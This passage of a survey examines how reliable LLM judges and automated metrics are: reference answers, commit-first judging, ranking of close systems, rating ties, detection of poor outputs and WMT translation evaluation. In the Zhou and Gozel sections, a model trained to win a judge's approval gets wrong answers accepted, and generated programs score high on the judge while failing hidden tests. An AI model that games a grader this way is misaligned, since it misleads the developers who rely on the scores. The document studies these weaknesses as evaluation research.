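*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found a similar contrast between tasks. With a reference, a small judge, Kev-4B, scored 88.0% on JudgeBench, where each question has one correct answer. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, it scored 28% with a reference, barely above chance, and 50% with a checklist. Many different responses can satisfy an instruction to answer in exactly three sentences, and a reference doesn't show which of its features the instruction required.

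### Without a reference, judges depend on what they can solve

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with unambiguous answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all of them. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses and were told to fail any response that was even partly wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

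Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each graded the responses with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with one written by a person. Every judge had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts when choosing between a right and a wrong response, again measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement.

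| Judge | Solved: no reference | Solved: own | Solved: human | Failed: no reference | Failed: own | Failed: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

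The questions a judge failed are probably harder in general, but difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the low agreement on them. With a human reference, GPT-4o reached 0.83 agreement on the questions it had failed (last column), so it could follow the responses well enough and mainly lacked the answer. Writing its own reference didn't help on these questions, since the reference usually contained the mistake. On the questions it had solved, its own reference raised agreement from 0.78 to 0.86.

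Marking one response at a time was harder than choosing between two. Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.46 on questions it had solved and 0.16 on those it had failed. With a human reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, did better, at 0.54 and 0.56. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. A current model would solve more of the questions and so need help with fewer, but nothing in these results suggests that it would grade well on those it still failed.

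The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges GPT-4o's answers as references, using only questions where experts had confirmed that those answers were correct. Agreement averaged 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with none, though the margins of error for 0.61 and 0.69 overlap. When people altered the references to contain a mistake, agreement fell to 0.21. Having someone check a model's answer may therefore be enough, but the check is necessary. When the researchers reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, they found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

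*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes a simple model of why judging follows solving. A judge without a reference works out its own answer, at least implicitly, and checks whether the candidate agrees with it. Suppose a question has k possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability c, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the others. If it accepts exactly those candidates that match its own answer, then

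P(accept a correct candidate) = c

P(accept a wrong candidate) = (1 − c)/(k − 1)

On a four-option question, a judge with c = 0.7 accepts 70% of the correct candidates and 10% of the wrong ones. At c = 0.25 both figures are 25%, so the verdicts contain no information. The model applies only when a question has a single answer and the judge grades without a rubric or outside evidence. Even then it may be too pessimistic, because a judge can sometimes spot a slip in a calculation that it couldn't have done itself.

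Small judges come close to this collapse on difficult material. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. A program could compute whether each answer was correct. With the answer key, Qwen3-8B agreed with the computed verdict 85% of the time but accepted 17% of the wrong answers. Without the key, neither Qwen3-8B nor a judge with 14 billion parameters could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

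### Too generous or too strict

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) first tested each judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether and where a reference answer appeared in the prompt. Across three languages, judges without a reference tended to accept wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings. These changes generally agreed with the human annotations, which covered part of the data.

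Judges are similarly generous when they rate responses on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate single responses to a sample of 5,000 prompts. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look good when judges have nothing to compare them with. This makes it hard to tell a good response from a better one.

Kumar and colleagues' judge made the opposite mistake. With neither the article nor a reference, it flagged 80% of the correct sentences in the news summaries. This may largely be because its instructions listed types of defect to look for, and the researchers counted a defect if the judge raised it in any of three runs. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had judges from the Llama and Mistral families grade one fixed set of programs. They rejected too many under a strict prompt and accepted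 too many under a lenient one. A judge that lacks the answer can thus look harsh or generous depending on the prompt, and changing the prompt to correct one fault may produce the other.

### Judges that override the reference

Supplying a reference doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the reference in the prompt. When the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement could be another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or a random person unconnected to football. Each judge graded two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would accept only the candidate that matched the reference in the prompt.

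Replacing the reference answers to a set of science questions with random ones lowered GPT-4o's judging accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. A judge that rejects both candidates scores 50%, so Llama must sometimes have accepted the candidate that contradicted the replacement. The judges' most common error was rejecting a candidate that matched the replacement.

Some of these random replacements are absurd, and a human grader might also refuse to apply them. Plausible replacements usually did less damage, but GPT-4o still lost 22 points on the science questions and between 8 and 13 on the other three sets. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points in every condition. Reasoning before the verdict also seems to help. With random replacements, Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on the science questions, while its reasoning version lost 14.

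Lee and colleagues then replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore compare an answer with a reference, and they failed mainly when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

These results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges mostly followed altered references and graded badly as a result. The difference may come from the kinds of questions used. A judge has learned a firm answer to a well-known science question, but probably not to one about the accounting treatment of a telephone lease. Overriding a reference can also be correct, as in the cases Krumdick and colleagues found where a judge identified the altered reference as wrong and graded the response correctly.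 It leads to wrong grades when the reference is right and what the judge learned in training is out of date.

### Committing to an answer first

If judges' grading without a reference answer depends on whether they can solve the problem, one possible remedy is to tell them to solve it before grading. Zhou found that this works only if the judge writes down its own answer before it uses the candidate answer.

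The test used school mathematics problems and wrong answers from a model trained to win the judge's approval. The judge, Qwen3-4B, could solve 93% of the problems by itself. Yet when it was shown a candidate answer and told to recompute the result independently, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write a line beginning "My answer:" before comparing, with the candidate still in view. It then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, and the answer on that line was correct 97% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a judge from another model family, accepted 3.5% under this commit-first method.

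A stricter version hides the candidate until the judge has finished. On all 1,319 test problems, Qwen3-4B then accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones.

A simple bound explains why the method works. Let a* be the correct answer, a the candidate and s the answer the judge commits to. The judge accepts only if s = a. When the candidate is wrong, a differs from a*, so a judge that accepts it must have committed to a wrong answer too. Therefore

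P(accept | candidate wrong) = P(s = a | a ≠ a*) ≤ P(s ≠ a* | a ≠ a*)

The right-hand side is the judge's own error rate on the questions where the candidate is wrong. If the judge reaches its answer independently of the candidate, a researcher can measure this rate by having the judge solve those questions alone. If the judge solves 93% of them, its false-positive rate can't exceed 0.07.

The observed 0.719 is about ten times this limit, so either the candidate influenced the judge's calculation or the judge never did the calculation. With the commit-first method, the rate was well below the limit because the judge accepts a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake, not just any mistake. Two models trained on similar data may share more of their mistakes, which would bring the rate closer to the limit.

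The method also rejects a correct candidate whenever the judge's own answer is wrong, and the bound doesn't account for these errors. A judge that solves 60% of a set of questions would reject about 40% of the correct answers to them. Zhou found that committing to its own answer first made the smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, worse at grading code, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

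### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 candidate programs per run, in batches, and each new batch built on the two highest-scoring programs so far. Half of the score came from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, and half from visible tests. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of hidden tests.

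| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

In the first task, the winning program merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge identified the line that caused this, described what it did and praised it as correct. Under the commit-first method, the judge wrote its own correct program, and the bad candidates no longer scored well.

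In the second task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted badly formed durations. In one of the two runs, the candidates ended up passing two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's program, while their average score was 0.99. Zhou's bound allows this result because a judge that always fails a task has an error rate of 1, and the bound then places no limit on how many wrong candidates the judge accepts.

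Gozel recommends a low-effort check beforehand: have the judge solve the task several times and run its solutions through hidden tests. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which fits the outcome on that task. But it solved the interval task only once in three attempts, and the method still worked perfectly there in both runs. Three attempts give a very rough estimate, and the method may have succeeded because the judge happened to commit to a good solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts. As an ordinary judge, it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96, so a larger model isn't necessarily the safer judge of a particular task.

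Few developers seem to use the commit-first method. Gozel examined 24 default judge prompts from eight popular evaluation frameworks and found none that used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test.

### Essays and advice

The commit-first method requires an answer that can be matched. If a response explains why pasta cooks slowly in the mountains, a judge can commit to a boiling point of "90 °C" and compare it with the one in the response. It can't check the whole explanation this way, because requiring an exact match would reject nearly every good explanation.

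Accepting anything similar to the judge's own version doesn't solve this. That version would be one acceptable output among many, like the reference summaries in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, and the judge could penalise a candidate for making a good point that its own version lacks. The bound would also no longer hold, because its derivation assumes that a wrong candidate can match the judge's answer only if that answer is wrong. A loose comparison could accept a letter of advice that is like the judge's sound letter except for one dangerous sentence.

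Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests, but leaves this to future work. A rubric written in advance could catch a missing warning in a letter about a medicine, but it couldn't rank two letters that both meet every requirement.

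## Comparisons with human rankings when outputs are close in quality

Most requests have no single right answer, so researchers often check a grader by comparing its ranking with a human one. They usually rank whole models, because an average over hundreds of answers is more stable than a judgement on one pair. Many graders look excellent by this measure, but the models in these tests tend to differ a lot in ability. A developer may instead be using the grader to compare two versions of the same model.

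### Restricting Kendall's tau to close pairs

As with pairwise accuracy, easy pairs can keep Kendall's tau high even if the grader orders the close pairs almost at random.

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) proposed calculating tau only for pairs of systems whose automated scores differ by less than a chosen margin. They based the margin on papers they surveyed, in which new summarisation systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Across all pairs of systems, tau between ROUGE and human ratings was 0.45 in one collection and 0.73 in another. For pairs within 0.5 points of each other, it was 0.08 and 0.00.

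*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to newer benchmarks, most of which use LLM judges. Its human rankings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In AlpacaEval, the best known of the benchmarks, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model, and the model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. A length-controlled version adjusts for answer length. Recent papers typically reported improvements of about two points on it.

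The table gives the values of tau that Xu and colleagues found for all pairs of models and for pairs with similar benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |
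| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.384 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 |

If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way is (1 + tau)/2, where tau is Kendall's rank correlation. By this formula, length-controlled AlpacaEval ordered about 93% of all model pairs the same way people did, but only 60% of pairs whose scores were within two points of each other. A two-point improvement on the benchmark was therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

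The individual figures are rough because few pairs are this close. WildBench, another benchmark in the study, shares 21 models with Chatbot Arena. These models form 210 pairs, but only 11 are within two points. WildBench ordered 8 of the 11 as people did, which gives a tau of (8 − 3)/11, or 0.455. Two more reversed pairs would have lowered tau to 0.09. One of its three mistakes was to place Llama 3 70B half a point above Gemini 1.5 Flash, which people ranked higher. The sharp fall in tau on every benchmark in the table is better evidence than any single value.

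Xu and colleagues date their human rankings to 15 May 2024, but their list includes a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. The exact figures may not hold for judges released in 2026.

### Whether the fall in tau is the grader's fault

Restricting the range of a comparison lowers almost any correlation, so a low tau on close pairs doesn't by itself show that a grader is worse at judging them. Suppose the gap between two models' scores equals the true gap plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that true gaps of every size are equally common. If the observed gap is g, the chance that the higher-scoring model is really better is

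P(correct order) = Φ(g/5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap of 10 points this is 98%, which corresponds to a tau of 0.95. For a gap of 1 point it is 58%, and tau is 0.16. The grader's error is the same in both cases. A better judge with half the error would raise tau for a 1-point gap only to 0.31.

We should therefore expect a low tau on close pairs from any imperfect grader. Measuring it is still useful because it helps developers judge, as the overall tau does not, how large a lead must be before it means much.

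Some ranking errors come from the benchmark's choice of prompts rather than from the judge. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points if every comparison is a simple win or loss, so even a perfect judge could put two similar models in the wrong order. More prompts would reduce this problem. When Deutsch and colleagues calculated automated scores on all 11,490 articles in a test set instead of the 100 that people had judged, the variance of the scores fell by about 99%. But extra prompts can't remove a bias that affects every comparison, such as a preference for a certain style.

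Comparing every model with a single reference model can also make weaker models hard to tell apart. If the reference is much stronger than two models, both lose nearly every comparison and get nearly the same score. Xu and colleagues tested this design with 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and no automated judge. They ranked models by their win rates against a single reference and compared this ranking with the official one, which combines votes between many different pairs. Tau was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the reference, and was lowest when the reference was the GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses. Each of these rankings used only a fraction of the votes behind the official one, so part of the disagreement must be noise.

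Human rankings of close systems are noisy too. Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the 100 judged articles and found that the resulting human rankings agreed with each other at a tau of at most about 0.80 to 0.85. At 0.85, 7.5% of pairs change order from one sample to the next, and most of these are presumably close pairs. If all of them were among the closest fifth, 37.5% of that fifth would change order. Tau between human rankings of those pairs would then be only 0.25, and no grader could be expected to agree with the human ranking there much better than that.

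This can't account for the whole fall, because Deutsch and colleagues chose the close pairs by their automated scores. Two systems with similar ROUGE scores may be far apart in human ratings, in which case ROUGE has missed a real difference. The size of the fall also varies between graders. On the closest fifth of pairs in one collection, tau was 0.08 for ROUGE-1 and 0.42 for BERTScore, which compares texts by numerical representations of their words. But that fifth is only 24 pairs, of which ROUGE-1 ordered about 13 correctly and BERTScore about 17. Deutsch and colleagues concede that they may have too little data for firm conclusions, and recommend collecting human comparisons between similar systems.

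Chatbot Arena has far more votes, but it takes many votes to rank models that are close in quality. A 21-point lead on its scale, the gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B, means people prefer the higher-ranked model about 53% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split takes more than a thousand votes comparing the two models directly.

### High quality or a narrow range

A grader might fail on close pairs because the outputs are similar, in which case it should have as much trouble with two poor outputs as with two excellent ones. It might instead fail because the outputs are good, in which case graders will become less useful as models improve.

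Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, raised the second possibility. Researchers had tested summarisation metrics against human ratings from 2008 and 2009, when systems were worse. Peyrard used a search algorithm to create about 160,000 summaries of widely varying quality, then kept those that beat a standard baseline on at least one of five metrics. The tau between ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared sequence of words, was 0.71 across the full range but −0.19 among the summaries Peyrard kept.

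The study compared metrics with each other and had no human ratings of the top summaries, so it could show that some of the metrics must be wrong about good summaries, but not which ones. Peyrard argued that a narrow range of scores did not explain the disagreement. The top summaries covered 38% of the full scoring range, while the older human-rated summaries, on which the metrics agreed well, covered 35%.

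Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, tested the objection more directly by dividing each document's score range into three bands of equal width. On the data from 2008 and 2009, the tau between BERTScore and ROUGE-1 was 0.57 over the full range, but 0.09 in the bottom band, 0.21 in the middle and 0.29 at the top. Other pairs of metrics also agreed much less within a band than over the full range, and no band consistently had the lowest agreement. This suggests that agreement depends more on the width of the range than on the quality of the summaries.

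Peyrard's selection rule probably lowered the figures further. A summary with a low score on one metric could enter the top set only if it scored well on another, which creates disagreement even between metrics that usually agree. Bhandari and colleagues sorted summaries into bands by their average score across metrics, which causes a milder form of the same problem. Within a band the average is nearly fixed, so a high score on one metric tends to go with a low score on another.

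Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compared LLM judges with human experts in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*. Three experts had rated 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. ChatGPT gave a reason and then a score for each summary. Averaged over the four qualities, its scores agreed with the experts' on which system was better in 58.5 of the 66 pairs of systems (88.6%), and in 7 of the 11 pairs with the closest human ratings (63.6%). GPT-4 agreed slightly less often, in 56 of the 66 pairs and 6.75 of the 11.

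Random guessing would get at least 7 of 11 pairs right more than a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues used human ratings to choose the close pairs, so the experts' own order is also least certain on these pairs.

They then calculated, for each system, how well the judge's scores for its 100 summaries correlated with the experts' scores, and compared this with the system's average human rating. The better the system, the lower the agreement tended to be. With ChatGPT as the judge, tau between quality and agreement was −0.64 for factual consistency and −0.61 for fluency. With GPT-4, the relationship was weaker for consistency, at −0.24, but reached −0.85 for relevance.

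A narrow range of human ratings could explain much of this apparent failure of judges on good outputs. The best systems had average consistency ratings above 4.7 out of 5, so nearly all their summaries must have received top marks. When human ratings hardly vary, a judge will correlate weakly with them even if it is as accurate as before. ROUGE's agreement with the experts showed no clear decline as systems improved, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because that agreement was so low to begin with (a tau of 0.12 for consistency and 0.06 for fluency) that it had little room to fall.

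Neither explanation makes the grader more useful to a developer choosing between two strong systems. But if closeness is the main cause, a grader can remain useful as models improve, as long as the differences it must detect stay large enough. Shen and colleagues also suggest that disagreement between two scoring methods is a partial warning sign of unreliable scores. They had ChatGPT score the summaries again by choosing from fixed descriptions of each grade. Where the two sets of scores agreed, the original scores tended to match the experts better on consistency and fluency, but not on relevance.

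### Bunched ratings and ties

When a judge rates each output separately, it can give the same rating to outputs that differ slightly in quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested judges on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair preferred by GPT-4. Ratings clustered near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred response higher in only 50.1% of pairs, gave equal ratings in 42.5%, and rated the other response higher in 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B gave equal ratings in 69%.

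A finer scale helped somewhat. With ratings from 1 to 10, Llama's ties fell to 27.1% and strict agreement rose to 61.2%, but reversals also rose, to 11.7%. Breaking ties by coin flip would give about 75% accuracy, compared with 71% on the shorter scale.

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, not with people. Some of the ties may also be reasonable, since every pair in the data has a labelled winner, even when the two responses are equally good.

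A judge's rating of the same response also varies from run to run. When each judge rated every response ten times, with some randomness in its output, the most stable judges gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40% to 50%. The average ratings of preferred and rejected responses were close together, so a small random change could determine which response in a pair scored higher.

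One remedy is to use the probabilities behind the rating. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Suppose a judge gives one response an 8 with probability 0.8 and a 9 with probability 0.2, while for another response the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Both will usually get an 8, but their averages are 8.2 and 8.4. In general, if p(i) is the probability of rating i, the score is

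score = Σ i × p(i)

Alternatively, the judge can answer whether the response is good, and the probability of "yes" is used as the score. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that predict quality from the judge's internal activations just before it writes a rating. All three methods always give the same score for the same input and rarely produce exact ties.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on ten sets of paired responses. Some of the preferences come from people and others from GPT-4. The researchers broke ties between written ratings at random.

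| Judge | Written rating, 1 to 10 | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 79–80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66 | failed | failed | 73 |

The weighted average added 4 to 6 points for three judges but took 10 away from Qwen3. Prometheus, a model trained specifically to grade, could not follow the new prompts at all. A developer would therefore have to test the method on each judge before relying on it.

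The weighted average is almost guaranteed to improve accuracy somewhat, because it breaks ties using a score that contains at least a little information instead of at random, though how much information is less clear. On pairs from the collection in which Llama had tied 27% of the time, it raised Llama 3.3's accuracy only from 73% to 75%. If the share of ties was similar and the other verdicts stayed the same, it broke the ties correctly about 57% of the time. The probabilities therefore seem not to reflect most of the differences that the written ratings missed.

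The gains were larger when the judges ranked many responses, as in best-of-N selection. The researchers collected responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the judges' rankings with GPT-5 mini's. Using the weighted average raised Llama's rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 and Selene's from 0.40 to 0.48. It lowered Qwen3's from 0.40 to −0.15, whereas a probe raised Qwen3's to 0.46. Even the highest of these correlations is modest, and the reference ranking again comes from another model.

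### Finding rare poor outputs

Rejecting poor outputs should be easier for graders than ranking good ones. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested this on summaries from the same collection Shen and colleagues used. They counted a summary as poor if people who had built summarisation systems rated it 3 or lower out of 5. GPT-4 and other judges then rated the same summaries. The table shows the percentage of summaries that were poor, the percentage of poor summaries that GPT-4 identified, and the percentage of summaries flagged by GPT-4 that were poor.

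| Quality | Share that were poor | Poor summaries found | Flagged summaries that were poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9 | 48 | 79 |
| Factual consistency | 9.6 | 71 | 65 |
| Fluency | 7.1 | 43 | 52 |
| Relevance | 21.1 | 69 | 44 |

GPT-4 accepted more than half of the incoherent summaries, and more than half of the summaries it flagged as irrelevant were acceptable. A developer who read only the flagged summaries would miss many problems. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal these errors. GPT-4 judged fluency correctly about 93% of the time, which is no more often than a grader that accepts every summary.

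The cut-off explains some of these mistakes. A summary rated 3 is mediocre and may be only slightly worse than one rated 4, so the test includes many borderline cases as well as obvious failures. The mistakes therefore don't show that GPT-4 would accept nonsense. The judges also confused one quality with another. They marked down coherent summaries for factual errors or bad capitalisation, and GPT-4 penalised short summaries for leaving out details.

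Crowdworkers did much worse than GPT-4. They found only 17% of the factually inconsistent summaries, and only 8% of the summaries they flagged were inconsistent, slightly below the share in the whole collection. A study that used their ratings as its standard would be unlikely to identify a good grader.

Averaging the ratings of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet slightly improved the detection of poor summaries. The F1 score, which combines the share of poor summaries found with the share of flags that were correct, rose by 0.02 or 0.03 over the best single judge on each quality. A panel of three weaker models brought no consistent gain.

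Some of the judges' apparent mistakes were errors in the human ratings. Li, Wu and colleagues reviewed the disagreements over fluency and found that 5% involved spelling errors that the judges had flagged and the human experts had accepted.

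## Evidence from machine translation

Automated graders of translations are tested against new human ratings every year, whereas studies of summaries and chat answers often reuse old ones. At WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, many systems translate the same texts and people annotate the results. Research teams submit graders, and the organisers compare the graders' scores with the annotations.

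Translation is a good place to test whether graders can rank good outputs. Most texts have many good translations, so there is no answer key for which is best, but anyone who reads both languages can check a translation against its source. Some graders compare the translation with a professional translator's reference, and others compare it only with the source. WMT tests both kinds on the same outputs.

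### How people score translations

WMT uses two annotation methods. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators mark each error and record its type and severity. Each minor error then subtracts about 1 point and each major error about 5, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores about −7. In ESA (Error Span Annotation), annotators mark errors and their severity but not their type, then rate the whole passage from 0 to 100. The guidelines describe 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". Two translations with no marked errors always tie under MQM, but an ESA annotator can give one of them a higher score.

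In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested 48 graders on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. Human annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for fourteen pairs and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) for two. The organisers chose texts that are hard to translate, and people annotated only the half that the systems had translated most differently.

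A grader had to do two things: rank whole systems by their average scores, and order different systems' translations of a single passage. For the system ranking, a significance test on each pair of systems gives one p-value from the human scores, p_h, and one from the grader's scores, p_g. The grader's credit for the pair is

1 − |p_h − p_g|

A grader loses little for misordering two systems that people could barely separate, and a lot for reversing a clear human preference. A grader with no information would score about 0.5. For single passages, the organisers counted how often the grader agreed with people about which of two translations was better, or whether they tied. They treated small differences in a grader's scores as ties.

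### Good at ranking systems, weak on single passages

The table gives some of Lavie and colleagues' results for the 14 language pairs that had references.

| Grader | What it does | Ranking systems | Ordering passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted LLM, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted LLM, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
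| YiSi-1 | Compares word representations with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained on earlier human scores, with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Baseline that reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Baseline that reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM-based graders were the best at ranking translation systems, but on single passages, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three places, ahead of every LLM and every grader trained on human scores. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs further analysis. A second set of human scores arrived too late for the main comparison, so there is no human figure to compare these results with.

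The two baselines show how low the passage scores are. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it agrees with people only when they rate two translations equally. Its result implies that about 19% of the pairs were ties. A grader that ordered every pair at random would be right on half of the rest, or about 40% of all pairs. YiSi-1, the best grader, reached 56%. Sentinel-cand can't detect whether a translation is faithful, yet it did about as well as GPT-4.1.

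Claude 4 scored below random ordering on individual passages, although it ranked systems almost as well as GPT-4.1. It probably gave many translations the same score, like the judges whose ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The organisers' method can treat a small difference in scores as a tie, but it can't rank translations with equal scores. Averaging scores over many passages can still separate the systems that produced them.

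The trained graders had a different problem at the system level. Some translation systems use such graders to choose or improve their outputs, which inflates those systems' scores. The organisers of the translation task had warned of this bias in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have done this, the score of COMET22, a widely used trained grader, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, which was still below chrF's score.

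The simple measures also need a good reference. In three language pairs, people ranked the reference translation around the middle of the translations compared. YiSi-1's score for ranking systems was 0.163 lower on these pairs than on those where the reference was clearly the best translation. Several LLM graders that use no reference did better on the pairs with weak references.

Human reference translations also rank first less often than they did. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of three in 2024. Across these years, annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair.

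Kim and colleagues also deliberately corrupted references. When they swapped in a wrong name, the translation's score rose in 23% of cases with the trained grader MetricX-24 and in 98% with chrF. The chrF result is odd because a wrong name should reduce the reference's overlap with a translation that has the right one, yet the average rise was 43 points out of 100. The altered references may have differed in more than the name.

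### Broken translations and the location of errors

Some WMT25 systems wrote in the wrong dialect or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if an annotator scored it below 10 and tested whether graders could detect these cases. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Target language | Second human annotator | Best grader | Baseline that reads only the source |
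|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 84 | 76 |
| Serbian | 86 | 74 | 8 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 67 | 18 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 54 | 26 |
| Estonian | 24 | 23 | 14 |
| Russian | 13 | 16 | 13 |

The comparison favours the graders because it uses the best grader for each language, with the cut-off that suited that grader best. People still did clearly better on the three languages where dialect or script was the main problem. In Estonian and Russian, the best graders matched the second annotator, but the two annotators rarely agreed about which translations were catastrophic.

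Graders were also poor at locating errors. Lavie and colleagues compared the characters marked by a grader with those marked by an annotator, giving half credit when the location matched but the severity did not. The second annotator's average F1 was 47%, compared with 13% for GemSpanEval, the best grader by this measure. In some languages, annotators marked whole passages as wrong, which raised the human average. The second annotator's F1 for Maasai, for example, was 93%. Without Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, the averages are about 27% for the second annotator and 10% for GemSpanEval. For translations from English into Chinese, the second annotator scored only 12%.

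WMT also invites teams to build challenge sets, which are examples designed to make graders fail. One of them, ACES, adds errors of chosen types to correct translations. In 2025, the challenge sets revealed graders that accepted fluent but irrelevant text, showed systematic gender bias and gave unstable scores to very poor outputs. Graders also agreed poorly with people on languages with little training data.

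### Comparing two translations criterion by criterion

One translation may keep the source's formal tone while another reads more naturally. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLMs compare such pairs separately on faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style. The translation that won more of these three comparisons won overall, and faithfulness was the first tiebreaker. Three annotators judged about 1,600 pairs of English-to-Chinese translations and about 1,600 pairs of Russian-to-Chinese translations.

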